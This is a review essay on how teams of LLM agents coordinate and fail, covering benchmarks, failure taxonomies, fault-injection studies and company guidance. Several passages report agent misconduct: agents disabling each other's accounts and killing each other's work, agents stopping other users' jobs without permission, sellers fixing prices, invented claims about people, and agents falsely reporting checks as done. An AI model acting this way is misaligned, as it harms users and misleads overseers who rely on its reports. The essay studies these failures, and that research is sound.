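In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions changed the code in conflicting ways. The agents worked in separate copies and could send each other messages. The system then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

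Pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. Each agent in a pair could take 100 steps, and raising that limit made no difference, so a shortage of steps doesn't explain the gap. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty and narrower on the hardest tasks, where a single agent usually failed as well.

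Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts in four of the five models but did not significantly affect whether the finished program worked. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still write incompatible code, as in one case where they never discussed the values their code should use.

Early plans were more useful than questions. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs that began with a message containing a plan and in 51.5% of other runs. This is a correlation, and agents may plan earlier on easier tasks, but the difference was significant in seven of eight difficulty bands. Successful pairs also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often.

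Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to identify the causes. The most common, in 42% of them, was that an agent received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32% an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported doing so, but the merged program contained no such check. Its partner couldn't verify this because neither agent could open the other's copy. Ordinary development tools let programmers see each other's changes, so this restriction probably accounts for part of the gap.

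In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brought its own feature, some of this drop would be expected because more features had to work. If features succeed independently, a 68.6% rate for two implies about 83% for each, so all three would work 57% of the time and all four 47%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder, but 46 tasks are too few to estimate the size of this effect.

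Newer models have partly overcome the problem of conflicting edits. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy browser game. Each group worked for 12 hours with a forum and a shared code repository. Agents proposed changes to the main version by opening pull requests.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents merged a share of their requests that fell steeply as the groups grew. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 requests respectively and closed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their requests, but largely because each agent kept to its own files.

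Anthropic measures this separation with a code-sharing score. An agent's score is the average proportion of each file that other agents wrote, with more weight on files where the agent wrote a larger proportion itself. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, which means it mostly worked alone. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a relatively high score with a high rate of merged requests.

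No group produced a good game: every one had a baffling interface and ran at a speed unsuitable for human players. The merge rate therefore measures how well agents avoid obstructing each other, and is a poor guide to the value of what they build. Avoiding shared files may also be a sensible way to divide a project, if someone checks that the parts work together.

Other work on team size measures cost more closely than quality. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents develop eight web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents for most of the applications and with six for a movie-ticket site, but total token use kept rising as teams grew.

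It would be a mistake to conclude that eight is the best size for a team. Suppose a project has a fixed cost *F*, each agent adds a cost *a*, and communication between agents adds a cost of *b* times the square of their number. The total cost and the cost per agent are then

$$T(n) = F + an + bn^2, \qquad \frac{T(n)}{n} = \frac{F}{n} + a + bn$$

The cost per agent falls to its minimum at $n = \sqrt{F/b}$ because the fixed cost is divided among more agents, and it would fall even if the added agents contributed nothing. At the minimum, communication costs as much as the fixed part of the project. Finding the best number of agents would also require measuring the quality of the applications, which Wu and colleagues did not do when they varied the number of agents.

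They did measure quality for their own system, in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists and limits their contact with each other. On five applications it completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, but used four times as many tokens. In a second comparison it completed 85.7%, compared with 82.0% for Claude Code, using about the same number of tokens but taking a third more time. The lead over Claude Code is too small to mean much, because the system's own score on one application, for borrowing equipment, was 78% in the first comparison and 100% in the second.

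### Sharing a budget, a queue or a calendar

In the experiments described so far, the agents had a common aim. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested teams of agents that each work for a different person but draw on one resource. They compared these teams with a single agent, the coordinator, that receives everyone's requests. The 77 scenarios cover four environments, and the table gives results for three of them with two Claude models.

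| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5: team, coordinator | Sonnet 5: team, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 30%, 64% | 12%, 32% |
| Queue for merging code before a release | Value of merged fixes, relative to the best possible | 81%, 92% | 78%, 93% |
| Full calendar at a clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5%, 84.3% | 65.3%, 74.2% |

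In the fourth environment, a group orders food or books a trip, and one person makes a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the team did.

The teams in the table could send messages. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But at the clinic, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them in comparable runs. Agents there could already read each other's notes on patients, so they needed direct messages less.

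Much of the trouble with the computing budget arose because nobody set priorities. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. Every version of the lead improved results at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 outperformed the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not.

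Telling agents the order of priorities may matter more than giving them a lead. In the code queue, teams reached 97% of the best possible value when a lead and all the agents knew the order and the lead dropped the last fix in the queue. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. This may also explain why a "CEO" agent made little difference in Anthropic's game-building experiment, where the groups had no comparable order of priorities.

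Group orders failed for a different reason. Agents almost always sent their users' requests to the agent placing the order, but the message reached that agent's context before checkout in only 47% to 67% of cases. The program delivered messages between turns, so an agent could pay while a message was still waiting. When a request was missing from the context, the team honoured it much less often.

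Paliskara and colleagues tested remedies on group orders that had failed, and included plain reruns as a control.

| What changed in the rerun | Opus 5: request honoured | Sonnet 5: request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Nobody can check out with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

A lead agent that acts on incomplete information doesn't help, and a simple rule in the software helped far more than adding a new role. The rule doesn't stop every kind of interference. Agents changed an order against another user's request at least once in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. More than half of the runs with the Claude models also contained an invented claim about someone, according to another model that judged the transcripts.

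Teams at the clinic often had the information they needed but didn't use it. When the facts arrived over several calls, at least one agent eventually knew everything relevant for 80% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book. Many agents offered a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment. Stricter instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5. These rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator was run without the stricter instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that teams are better.

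The coordinator also has the advantage of seeing all the requests, which real users may not allow, because people who bring their own agents may not want to share their information or hand over control. A high score for the group is also not always good for its members. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher.

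Teams also used a lot of computation. Communicating Opus 5 teams used about 3.4 billion tokens in one run of the 74 scenarios in the planned public benchmark, out of 5.4 billion for all the arrangements together.

Diffuse responsibility causes problems even when agents share a task. Jones (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams were less likely than single agents to check whether a whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away problems. The tasks included building software for detecting sepsis and for recommending news. Mutual criticism and a group chat did not reliably help, but making one agent responsible for safety did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the others. In the code queue, too, a clear statement of what mattered helped and more discussion did not.

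In *AgentWorld*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a game world in which 3 to 20 agents with different abilities have to combine their work over more than 50 rounds. They tested four models, mostly smaller ones, and the best succeeded on 52.0% of tasks. The agents confused their roles and lost track of shared plans. Because the tasks require several agents, there is no single-agent baseline to show how many of the failures came from having to coordinate rather than from the difficulty of the game.

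### Incompatible goals and identical choices

Some conflicts have no solution that satisfies every instruction. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. Each agent soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down each other's work.

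Over 120 runs per model, most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or never ended, while 98% of those between Mythos 5 agents ended in a truce. In some of the Mythos 5 runs, one agent had first locked the others out. The agents that reached a truce typically recognised that the others were following different instructions, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide.

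Agents with the same goal can interfere with each other because they are too similar. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name. Thirty people would probably have thought of many different names, but copies of one model that receive the same prompt draw their next step from the same probabilities. If the model chooses a certain name 60% of the time, about 18 of 30 copies will choose it, and adding more copies adds more collisions.

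Agents' tendency to make the same choice limits the value of voting, and when agents share a resource, it can do damage even if the choice is reasonable for each of them. For example, checking a queue often is a good way for one agent to get a job accepted. When Anthropic had a group of agents share a queue with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that checked it 30 times per second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

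Agents sometimes make similar choices even when they can communicate. In a group that could talk and choose any impressive project, more than half the agents built either a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects then ran into similar failures. In a pricing game, similar behaviour benefited the agents and harmed their customers. Sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and sellers without one still matched each other's public prices to the penny.

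Separate assignments, different background information, staggered starts or anything else that makes the agents' situations differ should reduce such collisions. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that its success depends on the prompts and on how readily the model cooperates.

### A search that benefited from coordination

The best result for a large group comes from a task in which agents can help each other without relying on each other. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, independent agents searched parts of the code that researchers assigned to them.

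With Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. The coordinating agents used more tokens in total (27 million versus 6.5 million) but fewer per vulnerability (about 102,000 versus 310,000).

About half of the vulnerabilities the group found, however, were outside the core code that the independent agents were told to search. The group found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so by 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 64, about 32 of them in the core code, compared with 21 for the independent agents. That is a far smaller advantage than the headline totals suggest. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability found in the core code.

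The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of coordination from the value of choosing where to look. It would help to add a group of independent agents that could search anywhere with the same 27 million tokens. Those agents might well have all searched the same places, as identical agents tend to do, whereas the agents with a forum specialised in different kinds of vulnerability and built their own tools.

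The task also avoids most of the difficulties in the coding experiments. If one agent misses a vulnerability, the other agents' work doesn't break, and the group can discard a false report without losing the valid ones. The two methods found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities, so the much larger search missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found.

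## What recorded runs show about why these systems fail

In the experiments above, researchers chose a difficulty and measured its effect. Traces of ordinary runs can show which difficulties come up most often. Researchers collect the traces, have people or models label what went wrong in each one, and count the labels.

The best-known count comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Experts read 150 traces closely and grouped the problems they found into fourteen failure modes, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Three annotators then labelled a small set of traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

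$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa corrects for chance because most modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who nearly always answered "no" would often agree. If chance produced 75% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean the annotators agreed 97% of the time.

People could not read every trace this closely, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection of more than 1,600 traces from seven systems. When compared with human labels, o1 matched 94% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the problems people had marked, and people had also marked 83% of the problems it reported.

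The table gives each failure mode's share of all labels, as reported in the latest version of the paper. The last two columns sort the modes by kind of problem and by whether an agent working alone could fail that way. These two columns are not part of MAST.

| Group | Failure mode | Share | Kind of problem | Possible with one agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Straying from the task | Yes |
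| System design | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | Coordination | Hardly |
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7% | Loop | Yes |
| System design | Losing conversation history | 2.8% | Inconsistency | Yes |
| System design | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | Loop | Yes |
| Misalignment | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% | Loop | Yes |
| Misalignment | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | Coordination | Yes, with a user |
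| Misalignment | Drifting from the task | 7.4% | Straying from the task | Yes |
| Misalignment | Withholding information | 0.85% | Coordination | No |
| Misalignment | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Coordination | No |
| Misalignment | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Inconsistency | Yes |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% | Failed check | Yes |
| Verification | No check or an incomplete one | 8.2% | Failed check | Yes |
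| Verification | Incorrect check | 9.1% | Failed check | Yes |

System design accounts for 44.2% of the labels, misalignment between agents for 32.3% and task verification for 23.5%.

In one design failure, ChatDev, the simulated software company, was asked to write a chess game that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4", but its agents wrote one that takes board coordinates. As an example of misalignment, Cemri and colleagues describe a supervisor agent that told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it didn't pass this on, and the logins kept failing. In a verification failure from another ChatDev chess program, the reviewing agents checked that the code compiled but never tested it against the rules of chess, so they missed bugs that appeared as soon as someone played.

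### How many of these failures need a second agent

Loops make up about 30% of the labels, failed checks 24%, straying from the task 19%, inconsistency 16% and coordination 11%. Only three failure modes would be nearly impossible with a single agent, and they account for about 4% of the labels.

In most of the inconsistencies counted here, an agent contradicts itself. MAST has no failure mode for two agents that produce conflicting outputs, such as different revenue figures for the same company. An annotator would have to label such a conflict as ignored input or a failed check, so the count doesn't measure how common these conflicts are.

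Agents that work alone get into loops. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, cites trace studies in which web agents lost track of their objective and repeated useless steps, and in which coding agents reread files and retried failed commands. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated office that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

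The 4% figure is not an estimate of how much failure coordination causes. Two agents can push each other into a loop that neither would enter alone, as when ChatDev's agents swapped roles and sent each other empty replies. A team may also ignore an agent's message on a task that a single agent would have failed anyway, in which case the ignored message may not have caused the failure. Separating these cases requires running a single agent on the same tasks and labeling its traces in the same way. Kim and colleagues included single agents in their count of errors and found that these agents also contradicted themselves and left out facts.

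A label doesn't even establish that the problem mattered, since Cemri and colleagues also found these labels in runs that succeeded.

### Attempts at repair

Repairing a system and measuring the result gives better evidence of why it failed than labelling the failure does. Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of repair on ChatDev and on AG2, a general framework that they tested on maths problems.

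| Version | ChatDev, writing programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4, maths | AG2 with GPT-4o, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better instructions | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% | 89.0% |
| New topology | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 88.8% |

In ChatDev's new topology, work continues until the chief technology officer agent confirms that the team has dealt with every review comment. The percentages in the first column match 8, 11 and 13 successes in 32 tasks, so the largest gain is five tasks. The extra rounds use more computation, which could account for some of the gain.

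Adding a section on checking the solution to the AG2 instructions worked at least as well as using a new team with a separate verifier. A developer could give much the same instruction to a single agent, so the repairs support the view that design matters but don't show that the original problem came from how the agents interacted.

### Finding the agent and the step at fault

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can automatically identify the agent and step that caused a run to fail. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, all running on GPT-4o. For each run, people identified the agent responsible and the decisive step, the one whose correction would have avoided the failure.

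The best method identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the step where the error occurred 14.2% of the time. About two thirds of the runs come from automatically assembled teams and have a median length of ten steps, so a random guess at the step in those runs would be right roughly one time in ten. The other runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with an orchestrator and specialist agents, and have a median length of about 33 steps. Zhang and colleagues concluded that even o1 and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models of the time, were not accurate enough for practical use.

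Later methods are better at finding the step, but the problem remains hard. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert each step into numbers, and a smaller model to look for anomalies. It outperformed methods that ask a language model directly, and it cost less. The method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had the highest step accuracy of those compared, but all of them were much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), many predictions for the Magentic-One runs were more than 30 steps away from the labelled step.

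Some of the labels are doubtful. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs and found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a call by the orchestrator and ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of these 25 runs, most often the web-browsing agent. The blamed agent may well have made a real mistake earlier, but nobody knows whether the team would have recovered, and a method can score well on these runs by attributing a software crash to the web agent.

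### Where errors enter long runs

Wang and colleagues also traced each failure back to the earliest fault whose effects lasted until the end of the run. They had Claude read 95 failed runs in full and fill in a 38-field record for each. All but seven of the runs came from Who&When.

In the Who&When runs, the first fault appeared a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. In 40 of these 88 runs, the first fault was at the step that people had marked as decisive. In 37 it was earlier, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. No person has checked Claude's records, so their partial match with the human labels is the main evidence that they are accurate.

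| How the error entered | Share of the 95 runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% |
| An invented fact, result or check | 26% |
| An observation misread or dropped | 11% |
| A fault in coordination | 8% |
| A fault in a tool or its interface | 7% |
| A defective task description | 4% |
| A fault in an outside system | 1% |

The first three rows make up 79% of the runs, and a single agent can make all of those errors. Failures rarely originated in coordination, but some that did were severe. In ten runs, all from the automatically assembled teams, the agents never saw the real question because a manager agent garbled the task or replaced it with a different one. A single agent that reads the question itself avoids this problem.

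Errors also spread between agents. Typically, one agent reached a false conclusion and sent it to another, which acted on it. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent mentioned the evidence but carried on, like the verifier that noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

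An agent or tool flagged an error in 29 runs, and agents tried to respond to some difficulty in 34, but no response fully removed the error. Magentic-One's orchestrator often detected that the team was stuck in a loop, but it changed the next action without correcting the false assumption behind the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

Wang and colleagues judge that an independent reviewer that reads the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs. They didn't rerun any runs with such a reviewer to test this, and experiments on verifiers show that reviewers often miss errors. Contrary evidence is also easier to spot for a reader who knows that the run failed. They labelled no comparable successful runs, so they can't say whether evidence is neglected less often when runs succeed.

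Runs with the same symptom can need different remedies. "Incorrect check" applied to 44 of the runs. The missed errors began as wrong decisions in 16 of them, invented facts in 16, bad handoffs in six, misread observations in four and defective task descriptions in two. A reviewer that looks up the source of each fact would catch many of the invented ones, but it could still approve an accurate answer to the wrong question.

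### Faults in messages

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged messages on purpose and compared the results with clean runs of the same tasks. This comparison can show what would have happened if a message had arrived intact, which labelled traces can't. They used 100 web, office and programming tasks, three team designs and three recent open-weight models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and two versions of Qwen).

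The researchers applied 15,882 faults, and 80.2% of the affected runs failed. This figure includes tasks that the agents would have failed anyway. It also doesn't measure how common such faults are in practice, because a fault was certain to occur in every run it covers.

The study's most useful finding is that 20.7% of failures with complete trace records were silent, meaning that the team carried on without any immediate sign of trouble and then failed. This share varied widely between faults.

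| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| An old message sent again | 10.0% |
| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Results lost or too late | 0% |

When a message never arrives, the program waits or stops, and someone can notice. A message that arrives with some of its evidence missing still reads normally, and the receiving agent accepts it. However, the test was strict. In one of the silent failures, the team's answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence behind the answer had not arrived.

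When Zhou and colleagues introduced faults into runs, teams with a "flat" design succeeded 53.0% of the time, compared with about 3% for the sequential and hierarchical designs. In the flat design, the worker sends its results both to a verifier and directly to the agent that makes the final decision. Most of the faults affected only the route through the verifier, so the deciding agent still received an intact copy. When the researchers lost or altered a message before the two routes split, the designs' success rates differed by less than one percentage point. A second route helps when it splits off before the fault occurs, but most of the 50-point gap is due to where the researchers chose to place the faults.

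Some teams recovered from losing a result by fetching more data. On administrative web tasks, 110 matched runs with DeepSeek in the other two designs lost a result in the middle of a loop of tool calls. The loop later fetched another table in 82 of them, and 74 of these runs succeeded. The 28 runs that did not fetch another table all failed. Repetition can therefore help a team recover when each round brings in new information, though a label such as "repeating steps" marks it as a defect.

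In a smaller follow-up, resending lost requests and blocking duplicates raised the success rate on those faults from 0% to 100%. Checking messages for missing evidence, and fetching it again when necessary, raised the success rate on incomplete messages from 55.6% to 100%. These simple safeguards failed when the same fault also affected every route for recovering the evidence.

In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), communication accounts for only 2.6% of the issues developers reported. But developers can report only the failures they notice, so the figure probably leaves out silent ones.

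### Whether the shares hold for other systems and newer models

The MAST shares depend on which traces are labelled and on the annotator. An earlier version of the MAST paper, quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), put system design at 41.8%, misalignment at 36.9% and verification at 21.3%. When Wang and colleagues applied the same fourteen labels to their 95 failed runs, the three verification modes made up about 40% of the labels, compared with 23.5% in the MAST paper, and "not knowing when to stop" made up about 2%, compared with 12.4%.

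Differences between systems are larger still. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to search 1,048 of the MAST traces for implicit failures. The model marked 785 in 223 runs of HyperAgent on software bugs, and one in 42 runs of ChatDev on multiple-choice questions. A pooled percentage therefore depends heavily on which systems supply the traces. The model used as judge also matters. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different models disagreed about the causes of failure when given the same runs and definitions.

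A different taxonomy can also leave out a problem. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers teams whose members keep their information private. Its taxonomy has no equivalent of MAST's most common failure mode, repeating steps, on the grounds that this mode presupposes a shared process, although agents working alone also repeat steps. It also adds problems that MAST lacks, such as failing to discover that another agent has a needed ability.

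The MAST traces come from models that include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama, all from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a new count of failures for 2026 models. Some older failures have probably become rarer. In *MASLab* (2025), more than half of AgentVerse's errors on two benchmarks with Qwen-2.5-14B were answers in the wrong format, which newer models produce less often. Anthropic's experiments also suggest improvement, since its newer models pooled private facts and settled conflicts far better than its older ones.

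Better models can't repair every kind of failure. Zhou and colleagues recovered at most 4.5% of the failed runs by switching between their three models, and 19% to 27% by switching to the flat design. The placement of the faults favoured the flat design, but switching models recovered few runs because no model can use evidence that never reaches it.

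## What companies report from systems in use

The experiments described so far mostly used short tasks and small teams of agents. Companies run agents for days at a time on jobs that cost thousands of dollars, and some publish what they learn. In June 2025, two of these companies gave advice that seemed to conflict.

### Anthropic and Cognition in June 2025

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Claude's research feature, a centralised system in which a lead agent coordinates several subagents that search in parallel. On an internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team split up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched for one thing at a time and failed.

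Anthropic reported the gain but not the underlying scores. If the gain is relative and the maximum score is 100%, the single agent must have scored below 53%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

In Anthropic's data, an agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

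A critic could read the 80% figure as evidence that teams win by spending more tokens. Anthropic, like Epoch AI, concludes that separate context windows let a system spend tokens that one agent could not use well. The figure can't show which interpretation is right, because it doesn't come from a comparison of one agent and a team with equal budgets. Part of the correlation may also arise because agents that give up early use few tokens and get the question wrong. Still, Willison gave up an earlier scepticism about multi-agent systems after reading Anthropic's account.

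Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave the opposite advice in a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the post, its two principles are that agents should share their full traces instead of single messages, and that every action contains implicit decisions, which clash when agents can't see each other's work.

Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. One subagent, assigned the background, misunderstands its task and builds one in the style of Super Mario Bros. The other, assigned the bird, builds one that neither looks nor moves like the original. Another agent then has to combine the mismatched pieces. Even if both subagents had read the full request, they could have chosen different visual styles. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*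 (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares this to the game of telephone. Hong and colleagues had made the same comparison when they designed MetaGPT.

The example is an illustration, not a measurement. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, calls Cognition's cases toy examples. But pairs of agents in the CooperBench experiment later had the same problem with real code.

The two companies were describing different tasks. Anthropic's subagents only read, so two agents that look up the boards of different companies can't spoil each other's work. In Yan's example, both agents write parts of one product. LangChain made this distinction at the time, arguing, according to Plushcap's summary, that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. Anthropic recommended teams of agents for work that divides into many parallel parts, exceeds one context window or needs many complex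 tools.

### How the advice has changed

About ten months later, Cognition announced that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. According to eChai Ventures' *AI agents*, Cognition's new rule is that extra agents may research or review as long as only one agent writes. Cognition still guards against the conflicting decisions Yan worried about, but no longer rules out a second agent because of them.

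Anthropic meanwhile became more cautious about ordinary business uses. Its January 2026 guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, names three situations that justify several agents. AI Tech Publishing's *When and How to Use Multi‑Agent LLM Systems* lists them as context pollution, parallel work and specialisation. Anthropic also warns in the guide that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then found that better prompts for one agent worked equally well (quoted in full by panicdev, 2026, in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*).

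The guide recommends dividing work by the context each part needs instead of by type of work, so the agent that writes a feature would usually write its tests too, because both jobs require the same knowledge of the code. MetaGPT divides work by type, with separate architect, engineer and tester agents.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) described five designs and the usual ways in which they fail.

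| Design | Suitable work | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and verifier | Output with explicit criteria | A verifier with vague criteria approves everything, or the two go back and forth without progress |
| Orchestrator and subagents | Short, separate parts | Details disappear on the way through the orchestrator |
| Team of lasting workers | Long, independent jobs, such as moving separate services to new software | Two workers make incompatible changes to the same files |
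| Message bus, where a router sends each event to the agents that handle its topic | Streams of events, such as security alerts | The router drops or misdirects an event and nobody notices |
| Shared store that all agents read and write | Research in which findings affect each other | Agents duplicate work or keep responding to each other |

Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents. Its list is based on experience and includes no failure rates, but parts of it match the controlled evidence. For example, the message bus's silent failures resemble those that Zhou and colleagues produced by removing part of a message.

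By October 2026, Anthropic was advising some customers to remove agents. Its *Building agents* (2026) reports that in comparisons at several companies, one agent with "skills" often did better than a team of subagents or one agent with a huge prompt, and was often cheaper and faster. Skills are packages of instructions that an agent loads only when it needs them, so it gets some of the benefit of a specialist without handing work to another agent.

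One company used about a dozen specialist subagents for customer service, which added delay and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. Anthropic often saw companies give each department its own subagent, so that the system mirrored the organisation chart. Each department also tended to test only its own agent, so nobody measured the result the customer received. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that one Anthropic customer measured roughly double the speed after changing its system.

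Unlike most company reports, these comparisons include a single agent. However, the customers are anonymous, and a company that rebuilds its system will probably fix other faults at the same time. Anthropic still recommends subagents when a long context measurably harms performance, when tasks can run in parallel and their contexts can then be thrown away, or when one agent has trouble choosing tools or following conflicting instructions.

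For shopping, Anthropic recommends using one agent from the start. 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the basket, the budget, the customer's preferences and the state of the order all belong to one conversation, and that every handoff would use tokens, take time and lose context. It also says that baskets grew by up to 35% at retailers that used the shopping agent. That figure may show that the agent sells more goods, but it doesn't show whether several agents would have sold fewer.

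### Coding projects with many agents

In the largest coding projects, many agents write one product, which breaks Cognition's rule. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions in early 2026. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

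The agents had no orchestrator and sent each other no messages. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system forced the second to pick a different one. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could generally resolve them.

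This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But the Linux kernel was a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to solve the problem. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were not causing the failure. If it failed, the program could narrow down the search by compiling some of those files with GCC too. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files. The external check therefore both caught errors and divided a task that the agents had been unable to divide themselves.

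The project had no single-agent control, so nobody knows whether one agent working for longer would have built an equally good compiler for less. A single agent in the same loop would still have incurred some of the cost, because each session began without any history and the agent had to spend time reading notes to learn the state of the project. Carlini does compare models, reporting that Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project.

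Adding agents did not remove the model's limits either. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke functions that had worked. Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code to start on one type of processor. The agents' compiler could only produce a version that exceeded Linux's size limit, so it calls GCC for that step. Even with all optimisations switched off, GCC also produces more efficient code than the agents' compiler.

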